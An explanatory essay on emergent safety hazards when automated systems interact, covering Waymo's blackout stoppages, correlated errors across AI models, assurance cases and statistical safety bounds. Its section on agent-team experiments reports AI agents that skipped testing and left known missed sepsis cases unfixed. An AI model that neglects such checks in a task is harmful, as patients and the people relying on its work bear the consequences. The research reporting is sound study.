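Waymo had deliberately made its cars inclined to ask for a second opinion. Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for the company, said at the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026) that Waymo had set this rule early in its deployment, out of caution, and that it had worked in smaller outages. The rule makes sense for one car, because a wrong decision at an intersection could injure somebody, whereas waiting a few seconds does little harm.

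That comparison holds only if the answer comes quickly. A car that has waited 18 minutes is an obstacle, and it delays bus passengers or a patient waiting for an ambulance. A car waiting in a traffic lane is also hard to describe as being in a minimal risk condition, the stable state a system should reach when it cannot continue, such as being parked off the road. The wait depends on how many other cars are requesting help, and a test of one car with one attentive assistant would not reveal this.

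The blackout also strained other resources needed to deal with stopped cars. It cut power to some of Waymo's facilities just as cars had to return to them. San Francisco's 911 service received 3,978 calls, against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls were 58% above average. The SFMTA acknowledges that most of the 911 calls had nothing to do with driverless cars, but dispatchers handling the extra calls also had to spend over two and a half hours on the phone to Waymo.

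Tesla told the CPUC conference that its ride-hailing cars in California had continued operating without interruption. Each of those cars has a human in the driver's seat, which is expensive but means that no car has to wait for a person to become available.

### The dispute over causes

Waymo attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests during an unusually large power cut. Within days of the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, offered other possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and labelled them as speculation.

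One possibility was that the power cut had also taken down wireless communications, so the cars could not receive help. In Waymo's account, the cars' requests reached the assistants and built up there, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of contact. Patchy coverage could still have made things worse. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected whatever the assistants proposed, and Waymo's accounts neither support this nor rule it out.

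Smith also suggested poor management of the queue, which seems more likely to have played a part. He had seen companies with inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays much longer than a shortage of staff alone would. If an assistant spends two minutes clearing a car to go when another robotaxi is blocking it, the car still cannot move, and the one in front is still waiting for an answer. Assistants may have to free particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that it had created a triage-type system for deciding which problems to handle first. This suggests that its earlier arrangements could have been better, although it does not show how much delay they caused.

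Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. Waymo describes largely the same mechanism, but Koopman holds the company responsible for being unprepared. He also thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble.

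The timeline partly supports his criticism. Waymo took about 55 minutes to suspend the service after requests surged, and the delayed ambulance and the blocked fire crew near Grant Avenue both fall within that period. Waymo said at the March hearing that it had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. An earlier suspension would probably have helped, but it would not have removed the cars at once, because many would still have had to drive through dark intersections to park or return to a depot.

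Waymo's claim that the whole event was novel is less convincing. San Francisco has earthquakes, and the city argues that widespread power and communications failures there are certain to happen again. The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

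The city's evidence has weaknesses too. The SFMTA concedes that the effects of stranded cars are difficult to separate from those of the power cut. City staff keep records to run emergency and transport services, not to evaluate robotaxis, and the agency believes that many incidents went unrecorded. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars, while the city recorded at least four, though its figure covers driverless cars in general. The three obstructed emergency responses are the strongest part of the city's evidence because they have specific times and places.

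On balance, the public evidence fits a surge of requests with a common cause, too few assistants to handle it, and a late decision to withdraw the cars. It does not show how much shorter the delay would have been with better management of the queue.

### Changes, undisclosed figures and the regulators

Waymo now has an alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals spike, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out and notify its cars. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars would not need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also reported more training for hotline staff and an open line of communication with the city during large events.

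The blackout setting reduces the number of requests instead of adding people to answer them. In the example, it would bring the rate from eight requests a minute back down to something closer to two. But the cars lose a human check that Waymo originally thought worthwhile, so the benefit depends on how well they judge dark intersections by themselves. The setting also covers only blackouts. Thick smoke or earthquake damage could make hundreds of cars ask for help at once, and the assistants would face the same problem unless Waymo had prepared for that case too.

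Outsiders cannot easily check whether the changes are sufficient. At the CPUC conference in January 2026, Waymo refused to give the number of stoppages, which it considered a trade secret. The judge, Robert Mason, asked how a raw number could be confidential, and Waymo released it voluntarily three weeks later. At the March hearing, the company declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic, what its ratio of remote operators to cars was, or when it would have more capacity. An analyst who had that ratio, the number of requests and the time each one took could replace the invented inputs in the queue with real ones. The location and duration of each stoppage would help show whether cars had blocked each other.

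As of early December 2026, California's regulators do not appear to have published a finding on what caused the stoppages. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August. Commission staff had asked the company in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and they found its answer responsive to their request. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the blackout as evidence that stalled Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for the vehicles' safe operation on public roads.

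After the blackout, the DMV said it was discussing emergency response with Waymo and other operators and developing rules for remote fleet operators, CBT News reported. The DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026, but that order followed incidents in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

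San Francisco supplied most of the evidence of harm but has no power to regulate robotaxis. It asked the state to make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) is a proposal from September in the same proceeding where the commission had questioned Waymo about the blackout. It deals with permits, exemptions, airports and purpose-built vehicles, and does not list emergency plans among its issues.

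## What AI components add to the problem

The arithmetic of San Francisco's queue would be the same without machine learning, and neither the collision over Überlingen nor the slowdowns behind cruise-controlled cars depended on learned components.

AI components make emergent hazards harder to foresee and guard against. Nobody can fully describe what a learned component will do. Copies of one model make the same mistakes, and even separately built models have many mistakes in common. Deployed systems change the data that models receive, and systems that learn or get updates adapt to one another. Engineers disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

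### No full specification

Engineers who connect two systems rely on a description of each. An engineer writing the braking logic for a truck in a platoon, for example, might need to know that the truck ahead will report hard braking within a tenth of a second. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how conventional engineering supplies such descriptions. Requirements state what effects the system must have on its surroundings, specifications define how each component behaves, and engineers check the finished component against its specification.

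Requirements for a learned system that detects road users would have to state what it must represent and how accurately, but Bloomfield and Rushby say that such requirements are typically missing. Developers train the system on examples and hope that it will work on all similar ones, but no document defines "similar". Inputs that look alike to people can also produce very different outputs, as when small stickers make a system misread a traffic sign. The designer of a neighbouring system therefore can't assume that a slightly different scene will lead to only a slightly different message.

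Unstable outputs of this kind contributed to a death in Arizona on 18 March 2018, when a self-driving car run by Uber hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle, alternated between "vehicle" and "other" for about a second, and then changed to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. As a result, the tracking software never correctly predicted her path.

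The tracker apparently needed labels that stayed the same for a while. Its designers could have built one that coped if the specification had allowed for several changes in five seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensors. They note that newer methods are better, but that nobody knows how to assure them. The detector and the tracker were in the same car, but in a system of systems they might belong to different organisations, for example if a camera at a junction reports pedestrians to passing cars.

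Testing can't easily replace the missing description. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Critical aircraft systems must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Conventional engineering needs far less testing because engineers already have good reasons to believe that the design has no faults. If they are 95% confident of this, *n* hours without failure support a forecast of roughly 10*n* more. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this tenfold gain may not apply to learned components. Sifakis thinks that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that safety-critical systems need, around one failure per 100 million hours.

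### Shared errors and redundancy

Redundancy is the usual remedy for an unreliable part. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects somebody. If the misses are independent, the car misses only 1 pedestrian in a million.

If 10% of each detector's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a type of clothing missing from both sets of training images, these misses alone give a joint miss rate of 0.1 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate for independent misses.

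| Share of misses with a common cause | Both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

A large common cause is fairly easy to find. In a test with 50,000 pedestrians, a common-cause share of 10% would produce about five joint misses, while independent detectors would probably produce none. But a share of only 0.1% would double the rate of joint misses, and ruling that out would take millions of pedestrians. The test would also have to include the cases that are hard for any detector. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence, and they call multiplying the failure rates naive. They mention a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human-driven car threw under a self-driving one, and ask whether any training set would have included such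 a case.

Two copies of one model with the same input give almost no protection against the model's own errors. Buying from different developers should help, but evidence from language models suggests that it may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

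joint error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The p₁p₂ term is the joint error rate expected if the models' errors were independent, and the rest comes from their tendency to err together. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint error rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from one method of reading the models' internal activity. With another method, the joint error rate rose slightly. Correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, because the models were wrong often enough that many errors would have coincided by chance. A partner from another family can also be less accurate, which raises the p₁p₂ term.

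For detectors that rarely miss, correlation accounts for nearly all of the joint rate. With the two detectors above, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would improve the joint rate from about 1 in 2,800 to about 1 in 3,800, which is useful but still far from one in a million. Correlations between pedestrian detectors may differ from those between language models, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the joint rate is to correlation.

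Measuring how often two models fail together can understate how often a larger group does. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on pairs predicted 2.3%. The true rate is quite uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and mistakes in the answer key would also have made every model appear to fail. Still, a third or fourth detector may add less than a test of pairs suggests.

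*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar errors. In one case, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the models have no publicly stated connection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. This is weaker evidence, because forecasting errors can also correlate when the outcomes are hard to predict. For example, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

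Copies can also interfere with each other when none of them is mistaken. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, using AI agents, which are language models set up to take actions. In one test, nine agents each had one job left and one chance to send it to a server. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. The agents had just received correct evidence that A was working again after a failure. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, all nine agents in every group chose A, so six jobs succeeded and B received none.

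Giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average to 7.25 jobs. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The agents had been choosing alike because their inputs were identical, and the different numbers spread out their choices. The remedy depends on the model, since Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A every time, whatever numbers it received.

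### Deployment changes the data

A learned component works best on data that resemble its training data. Once it is in use, its own actions and those of its neighbours affect the data it receives.

In another of their tests, Ezaki and colleagues gave 16 agents a report of how many jobs had gone to each server in the previous round. Both servers worked normally throughout. All 16 agents chose A, which could take only six jobs. The ten rejected agents all switched to B. B accepted two of them, and the other eight all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the report, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. The report was accurate, but the agents' next choices changed the crowding it described.

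Hiding the report does not always help. In one test, A recovered from a failure while its status page still listed it as down, and the same kind of report showed that A was working. Agents using Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20% of deadlines with the report and 74% without it.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a future power grid in which AI agents in homes run flexible appliances, such as washing machines, in response to prices. Suppose the agents in 100,000 homes learn from past prices that electricity is cheap at 2 a.m., and each moves a 2-kilowatt load to that hour. Together they add 200 megawatts of demand, so the hour may no longer be cheap. If the agents then learn from the new prices, they may all move the loads to 4 a.m.

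The change can also take years. Darius and colleagues describe models that are trained on web pages containing other models' errors and then add more errors to the web, which degrades the next generation's training data. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that developers often use another AI system to label training data, because there is too much for people to label. If two carmakers used the same labelling system, their detectors could inherit the same mistakes, and a purchaser who chose both for redundancy might never find out.

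### Mutual adaptation

A test of two systems together is valid only while both behave as they did in the test, and systems that learn can change their behaviour. One agent's best action often depends on what the others do, so when it learns a new response, it changes the problem that its neighbours were learning to solve. Darius and colleagues note that such agents may keep adjusting to each other without settling. They cite an experiment by Everett and Roberts in which one agent suddenly changed its strategy, and a learning method that did not allow for the change performed worse than methods that did.

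Agents can adapt to each other through software updates, even if they don't learn while they operate. For example, one company's cars might usually yield when another car edges into a gap. A second company retrains its cars on recent traffic, in which edging in nearly always worked, so they start edging in sooner. The first company notices more hard braking and updates its cars to yield less often. Each company has tested its update against the other's old behaviour, so the two new versions first interact on the road.

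The number of software combinations to test grows quickly. If five companies each have three software versions in use, there are 90 possible pairings between cars from different companies, and every release adds 12 more. Cars that learned during operation would be even harder to test, because their software would have no fixed version. So far, the case for mutual adaptation as a hazard rests mostly on simulations and scenarios, whereas researchers have measured the amplification of slowdowns on roads.

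### Experiments with teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a coder agent. All nine agents used the same Claude model, and the coders could not message each other.

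The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal. At $4,000 for each of them and $500 for everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.

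The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored on average 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result on one task therefore does not reliably predict how a team will do on another.

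Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the whole program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Statistical adjustment for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points.

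This adjustment shows an association, which may not be causal. Another Claude model judged from transcripts whether each behaviour had occurred, and it had access to the run's outcome. On the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Changing the team's organisation gives better evidence of cause. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any module, raised the sepsis score by about 26 points. Having the manager write a safety specification raised it by 15. The coders did not test more, so this gain apparently came from more cautious choices. Combining the two measures raised the score by 32 points and was the most reliable arrangement on both tasks. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

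By Maier's tests this team is not a system of systems, because it has one manager and one purpose. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer by giving each user a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which users' requests compete for something limited, and compared a team of such agents with one coordinator that serves everybody. Agents in the teams could message each other. The results for Claude Opus 5 include:

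| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with facts arriving over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

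In the fourth setting, a shared food order or booking, the coordinator honoured one user's specific request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied between settings. In the computing budget setting, many agents never acted. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams often had the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They did better without direct messages, succeeding in 81% of cases compared with 70%, though they could still share patient notes. In the shared orders, agents often checked out before reading a message that was already waiting.

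The remedies that worked also varied by task. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but giving one agent sole control of the checkout did not help with shared orders. When failed Opus 5 orders were rerun, 47% honoured the request with sole control, compared with 46% with no change. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Assigning responsibility therefore does not always work, although the safety lead in the sepsis task had good results.

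### How far office tasks bear on physical systems

The percentages from these experiments should not be applied to traffic or power grids. Inaction can do more harm on a road, where a stationary car can block an ambulance, than in an office task, where it leaves a job undone. Cars must also react within fractions of a second, and they use different software from an agent that books appointments. Both studies use a single agent in charge of everything as the baseline, and public roads have no such agent.

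How the teams failed is more likely to carry over to physical systems. The sepsis teams resemble a platoon in which every maker checks its own truck and nobody checks the gaps between trucks. The shared orders show that delivering a message does not ensure that it is read in time. In at least 94% of completed orders, the request had reached the agent that checked out, but that agent had read it before checkout in only 47% to 67%. A platoon test should therefore check both whether a warning arrives and whether the truck uses it before acting. These comparisons are hypotheses that still need to be tested on physical systems.

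More directly, if a hospital used a triage program written by a team of agents, the team's failure to test the whole program could harm patients.

### A classification of risks from interacting AI

Darius and colleagues collected 17 risks from existing research and from two invented scenarios, one about the power grid and one about a welfare system. They sorted the risks into seven categories.

| Category | Risks |
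|---|---|
| Communication | Too little interaction; oversensitivity to changes in others' behaviour; uncontrollable communication |
| Start-up | Early errors that spread and persist |
| Limit (long-run patterns) | Declining quality when models train on each other's output; strong coupling; herding; sensible individual adaptation that reinforces a bad pattern |
| Exit | Distrust that makes members leave |
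| Coalition-building | Echo chambers; a few agents controlling many; tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Misuse of a shared resource; discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Unpredictable evolution; lack of safety at system level; chaotic behaviour |

Darius and colleagues also use Fromm's older typology, which sorts emergent behaviour by its feedback. In type I, the parts shape the whole without being affected by it. In type II, the whole also affects the parts, and the result is unstable if all the feedback pushes in the same direction. Type III has many feedback loops, and type IV covers the appearance of entirely new systems, such as life. They consider only types II and III relevant to interacting AI agents.

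San Francisco's queue fits this scheme well. It involved a shared resource, and if waiting cars blocked others and so caused more requests, it was an unstable type II system. The growing slowdowns behind cruise-controlled cars fit badly. They look like type I because each car on a straight road affects only the cars behind it. Learned controllers that follow one another could produce the same pattern, and an analyst who set type I aside would miss it.

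Shared error doesn't fit clearly into the classification by Darius and colleagues either. They explain strong coupling as agents relying on one another, which doesn't cover agents that reach the same decision independently. Herding is closer, but they class it among patterns that develop over a long time, whereas two copies of a detector can miss the same pedestrian on their first day.

The classification also names outcomes better than it explains them. All four settings in *Worse Together* involve a poorly used shared resource, yet they needed different remedies. "Lack of system-level safety" describes almost any emergent hazard without identifying a mechanism. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete and leave prevention to later work. An engineer could use the list as a set of prompts, much like Redmond's classes, but would still have to work out the mechanism in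 each case.

### How much of this is due to AI?

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* that engineers attribute too many safety problems to AI. In their view, much of the difficulty arises because automated cars are complex and drive in an open world, where developers cannot foresee every situation. A car with only hand-written rules would face the same problem.

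Nolte and colleagues give the example of an automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a hidden pedestrian is about to step out. If the specification does not mention that hidden areas may contain people, the car may drive too fast to stop. Developers can have this gap in their understanding of the road however they build the software. If they use machine learning, closing the gap may also require training data with suitably labelled examples of hidden areas. Nolte and colleagues accept that some problems are specific to AI. People cannot follow a large model's inner workings, its output can change sharply after a small change in input, and developers have to justify their choice of training data.

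Incomplete specification is only partly an AI problem, because nobody can write complete requirements for an open world, with or without AI. But even when a large learned model has excellent requirements, engineers can't inspect it and tell the designers of neighbouring systems what it does, as they usually can with a hand-written rule.

Shared error is also only partly a new problem. Copies of a conventional program have the same bugs, and separately designed conventional systems can fail on the same hard cases. Machine learning adds common causes of error that are difficult to find, such as overlapping training data or a shared labelling system, and comparing two designs may not reveal them.

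Most changes in inputs are not specific to AI. Drivers who all follow the same traffic report can fill the road it recommends, and simple rules for choosing a server could produce the same swings that the agents produced. Learning makes a component depend more on past data. A hand-written rule can also fail when conditions change, but its designers can often state the assumption that no longer holds.

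Whether mutual adaptation is a problem specific to AI depends on when the learning takes place. Conventional software updates can also make two systems incompatible, so updates alone do not make the problem specific to AI. But systems that learn during operation can change their behaviour without any release that engineers could test. Nolte and colleagues argue that AI is less special than it seems, but they exclude these systems from their argument and describe them as a whole additional category of challenges. Mutual adaptation would be hardest to control in these systems.

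## Why a safety claim means nothing without a stated environment

Engineers often cannot fully describe what an AI component will do, but they can state where they intend it to work and what for. Every safety claim depends on that statement. For example, a delivery robot that relies on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, may be safe in an office with wooden doors but dangerous in one with glass doors, which lidar can miss. The claim that the robot is safe is therefore neither true nor false until somebody specifies the office.

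### Hazards, requirements and tests

In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. Like Axelsson's form for a risk statement, this definition includes the environment, so listing system states is not enough to identify hazards.

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h and can detect an obstacle 40 metres ahead. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, it stops about 14 metres after the brakes engage. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 98 metres. Driving at that speed with that detection range is therefore a hazard on a road that may be icy, but not on one that is always dry.

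The safety requirement also depends on whether there is ice. To stop within 40 metres of braking, the car must stay below about 84 km/h on dry asphalt and below about 32 km/h on ice. The choice of tests depends on the ice too, because a thousand successful stops on a dry track are good evidence that the car will stop safely in a desert but almost no evidence that it will do so in a Norwegian winter. Without knowing the road conditions, an engineer can't list the hazard, set the speed limit or plan the tests.

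Bloomfield and Rushby think that assumptions about the environment are often the most difficult and error-prone part of engineering a system. Mistakes in them are also hard to catch, because engineers make their later checks under the same assumptions. If those assumptions leave out ice, a car can pass every check and still slide into a pedestrian.

### The top of the SACE argument

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems puts the environment at the top of the safety case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, arrange a safety case as a tree, in which narrower claims and finally evidence support each broad claim. For a delivery robot in an office, the top of the tree would look like this:

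1. The robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
2. That claim divides into two. The robot is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and it remains sufficiently safe outside it.
3. The inside claim rests on a narrower one, that the developer has sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios the robot may meet in that context.
4. To support this, the developer argues that the robot's design satisfies a set of safety requirements, and that these requirements deal with the scenarios.

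The division in the second step covers every case, because the robot is always either inside its context or outside it. The claim about operation outside the context covers both planned cases, such as a person taking over the controls, and accidental ones. This claim needs its own evidence, which a later section describes.

The operating context has three parts: the conditions in which the robot works, the tasks it performs by itself, and the scenarios it may meet. The first is the operational design domain (ODD), which SACE calls an operational domain model. Hawkins and colleagues also require a separate argument that the context is complete and correct. For the office robot, "doors" would be too coarse an entry because a door's material determines whether lidar can detect it. A shuttle bus in a pedestrian area would need a more detailed entry than "people" because the differences between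 children and adults affect safety. With too much detail, however, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

Each hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the decision the system takes. For example, a robot is following its planned path, a stationary object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Without the object, the same decision is safe. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately leave out what the robot believes about the object. A wrong belief may explain why the robot kept going, but the collision requires only the object and the decision.

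The argument has a weak point even inside the stated context, because its safety claim there also covers scenarios that nobody has thought of and so nobody has mitigated. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a complete list of scenarios is impossible for somewhere like a city street. They recommend reviews by people with varied experience, simulation, and comparison with data from systems already in use. They also take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so others must settle that difficult question.

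### What 3 million hours without harm can show

The number of accidents a system has also depends on its environment, so a developer can't avoid this analysis by letting the system run and counting them.

Suppose a fleet of cars drives for *T* hours without causing harm. If the true rate of harmful events is λ per hour, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λT). Statisticians obtain a 95% upper bound by finding the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

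λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

If a fleet runs for 3 million hours without harm, the upper bound on its rate of harm is about 1 in a million per hour. At any higher rate, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through those hours without harm.

The calculation applies to future driving only if the 3 million hours contain the same mix of conditions as future driving. Suppose the cars spent only 3,000 of those hours, or 0.1%, in snow. For snow alone, the bound is 3 / 3,000, or 1 in 1,000 per hour. The record can't rule out that the cars never cause harm in clear weather but cause harm about once every 1,000 hours in snow. Such cars would have had about three harmful events on average in the trial, with a 5% chance of none.

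The company now expands to a city where 10% of driving is in snow. The bound on the total rate becomes 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000 per hour. That is a hundred times higher than before, although the car and its record are unchanged.

| Share of future driving in snow | 95% upper bound on harmful events per hour |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (as in the trial) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
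| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The car may in fact be excellent in snow. The bound measures what the evidence can exclude, and 3,000 hours exclude very little.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give the general rule. If condition *i* made up *tᵢ* hours of the trial and will make up a share *pᵢ* of future operation, then:

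upper bound = ln(20) × the largest value of pᵢ / tᵢ

The trial puts a plausible upper limit of about three on the total number of failures expected during it, but it doesn't show how those failures would be divided among conditions. The formula uses the largest value because, in the worst case, all three would come from the condition whose hours will grow most relative to its hours in the trial.

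Before the British nuclear power station Sizewell B opened, the system that shuts down its reactor in an emergency went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 emergencies. In a smaller worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of emergency, which gives an upper bound of about 1 failure in 1,000. Only six of the tests are of the third kind. If that kind rises from 0.2% to 10.2% of real emergencies, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000.

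Engineers can fix this with fairly few extra tests if they know in advance which condition might become more common. With 300 extra tests of the third kind, the bound in the changed environment is only about 2.2 in 1,000. With 300 extra tests of every kind, it stays at the original 1 in 1,000 even if any one kind becomes that much more common. In the car example, about 300,000 hours in snow would restore the bound of 1 in a million. But someone first has to identify snow as a separate condition and record how many hours the cars spent in it. Outsiders can't make this correction if a company publishes only its total hours.

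### The cost of a little time outside the domain

Time outside the ODD can dominate the total risk even if it is rare. Suppose that a car causes harm once in a million hours inside its domain and once in 1,000 hours outside it, and that it spends 0.5% of its time outside. Its total rate is:

0.995 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.005 × 1/1,000 ≈ 6 in 1,000,000 per hour

The total is about six times the figure for driving inside the car's domain, and five-sixths of it comes from the one hour in 200 that the car spends outside. If the developer made the car ten times safer inside its domain, the total would fall by only about 15%. Halving the time spent outside would reduce the total by about 42%.

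If a self-driving car's hourly accident rate is 1,000 times higher outside its operating domain than inside, spending one hour in 1,000 outside would make its overall rate about double the inside rate. To keep the increase to a tenth, the car could spend no more than one hour in 10,000 outside. An accident rate for driving inside the domain can therefore be accurate and still badly understate the danger to the public. The outside rate in this example is invented, and developers will usually know much less about it than about the inside rate because they try to avoid driving outside the domain.

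### Members that depend on each other's promises

In a system of systems, each member is part of the others' environment. SACE calls for developers to consider how a system interacts with others, but it does not explicitly cover the extra safety problems that arise when several systems work together. The owner of each truck in a platoon could follow SACE carefully and still have to guess what the other trucks will do.

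Computer scientists have a standard way of dealing with this, called assume-guarantee reasoning. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, describe each component by a guarantee that it keeps only if its environment meets an assumption. A truck maker might guarantee that its truck will never hit the one ahead, assuming that the truck ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit. To combine several such components, an engineer checks three things:

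1. The members' guarantees together produce the property wanted of the whole.
2. Each member's assumption follows from the other members' guarantees and from what the engineer assumes about the world outside the whole.
3. Each member really does keep its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

The advantage is that the work can be split by company. Each maker can do the third check privately on its own truck. Somebody can do the first two on paper, using a list of assumptions and guarantees, without seeing any maker's software.

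Cruise-controlled cars that amplify slowdowns would fail the second check. In the seven-car test by Gunter's group, a 6 mph slowdown grew to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. A car that amplifies this much can guarantee only that it will slow by up to about 7.4 mph if the car ahead slows by up to 6 mph. If the next car has the same guarantee, a 7.4 mph slowdown exceeds the 6 mph its guarantee assumes. An engineer who had both guarantees could find this problem without a seven-car road test.

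Stating an assumption about the environment does not enforce it. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a computer whose maker assumes that nobody presses two keys at once. The computer can't prevent this, and the guarantee no longer applies if it happens. In logic, a statement of the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" stays true when the assumption is false. A truck maker's claim can therefore remain correct after a crash in which the truck ahead braked harder than the claim assumed.

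#### When circular promises fail

If two members rely on each other, the reasoning is circular. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows with a tiny example that such reasoning is sometimes valid and sometimes not. In the example, two programs each control one number, which starts at 0, and each repeatedly copies the other's number into its own.

Suppose each of two programs guarantees that its number will always be 0, provided the other's always is. Then both numbers stay at 0, because the first program to change its number would break its guarantee while the other's number was still 0.

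Now suppose each program guarantees that its number will eventually be 1, assuming that the other's eventually is. Both programs keep this guarantee too, because each would copy a 1 if it ever found one. The same circular argument would conclude that both numbers reach 1, but they stay at 0 for ever. The argument fails here because there is no moment at which either program first breaks its guarantee.

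Abadi and Lamport proved that circular reasoning of this kind is sound, under some technical conditions, if every assumption is that something bad never happens. It can fail if members assume that something good will eventually happen.

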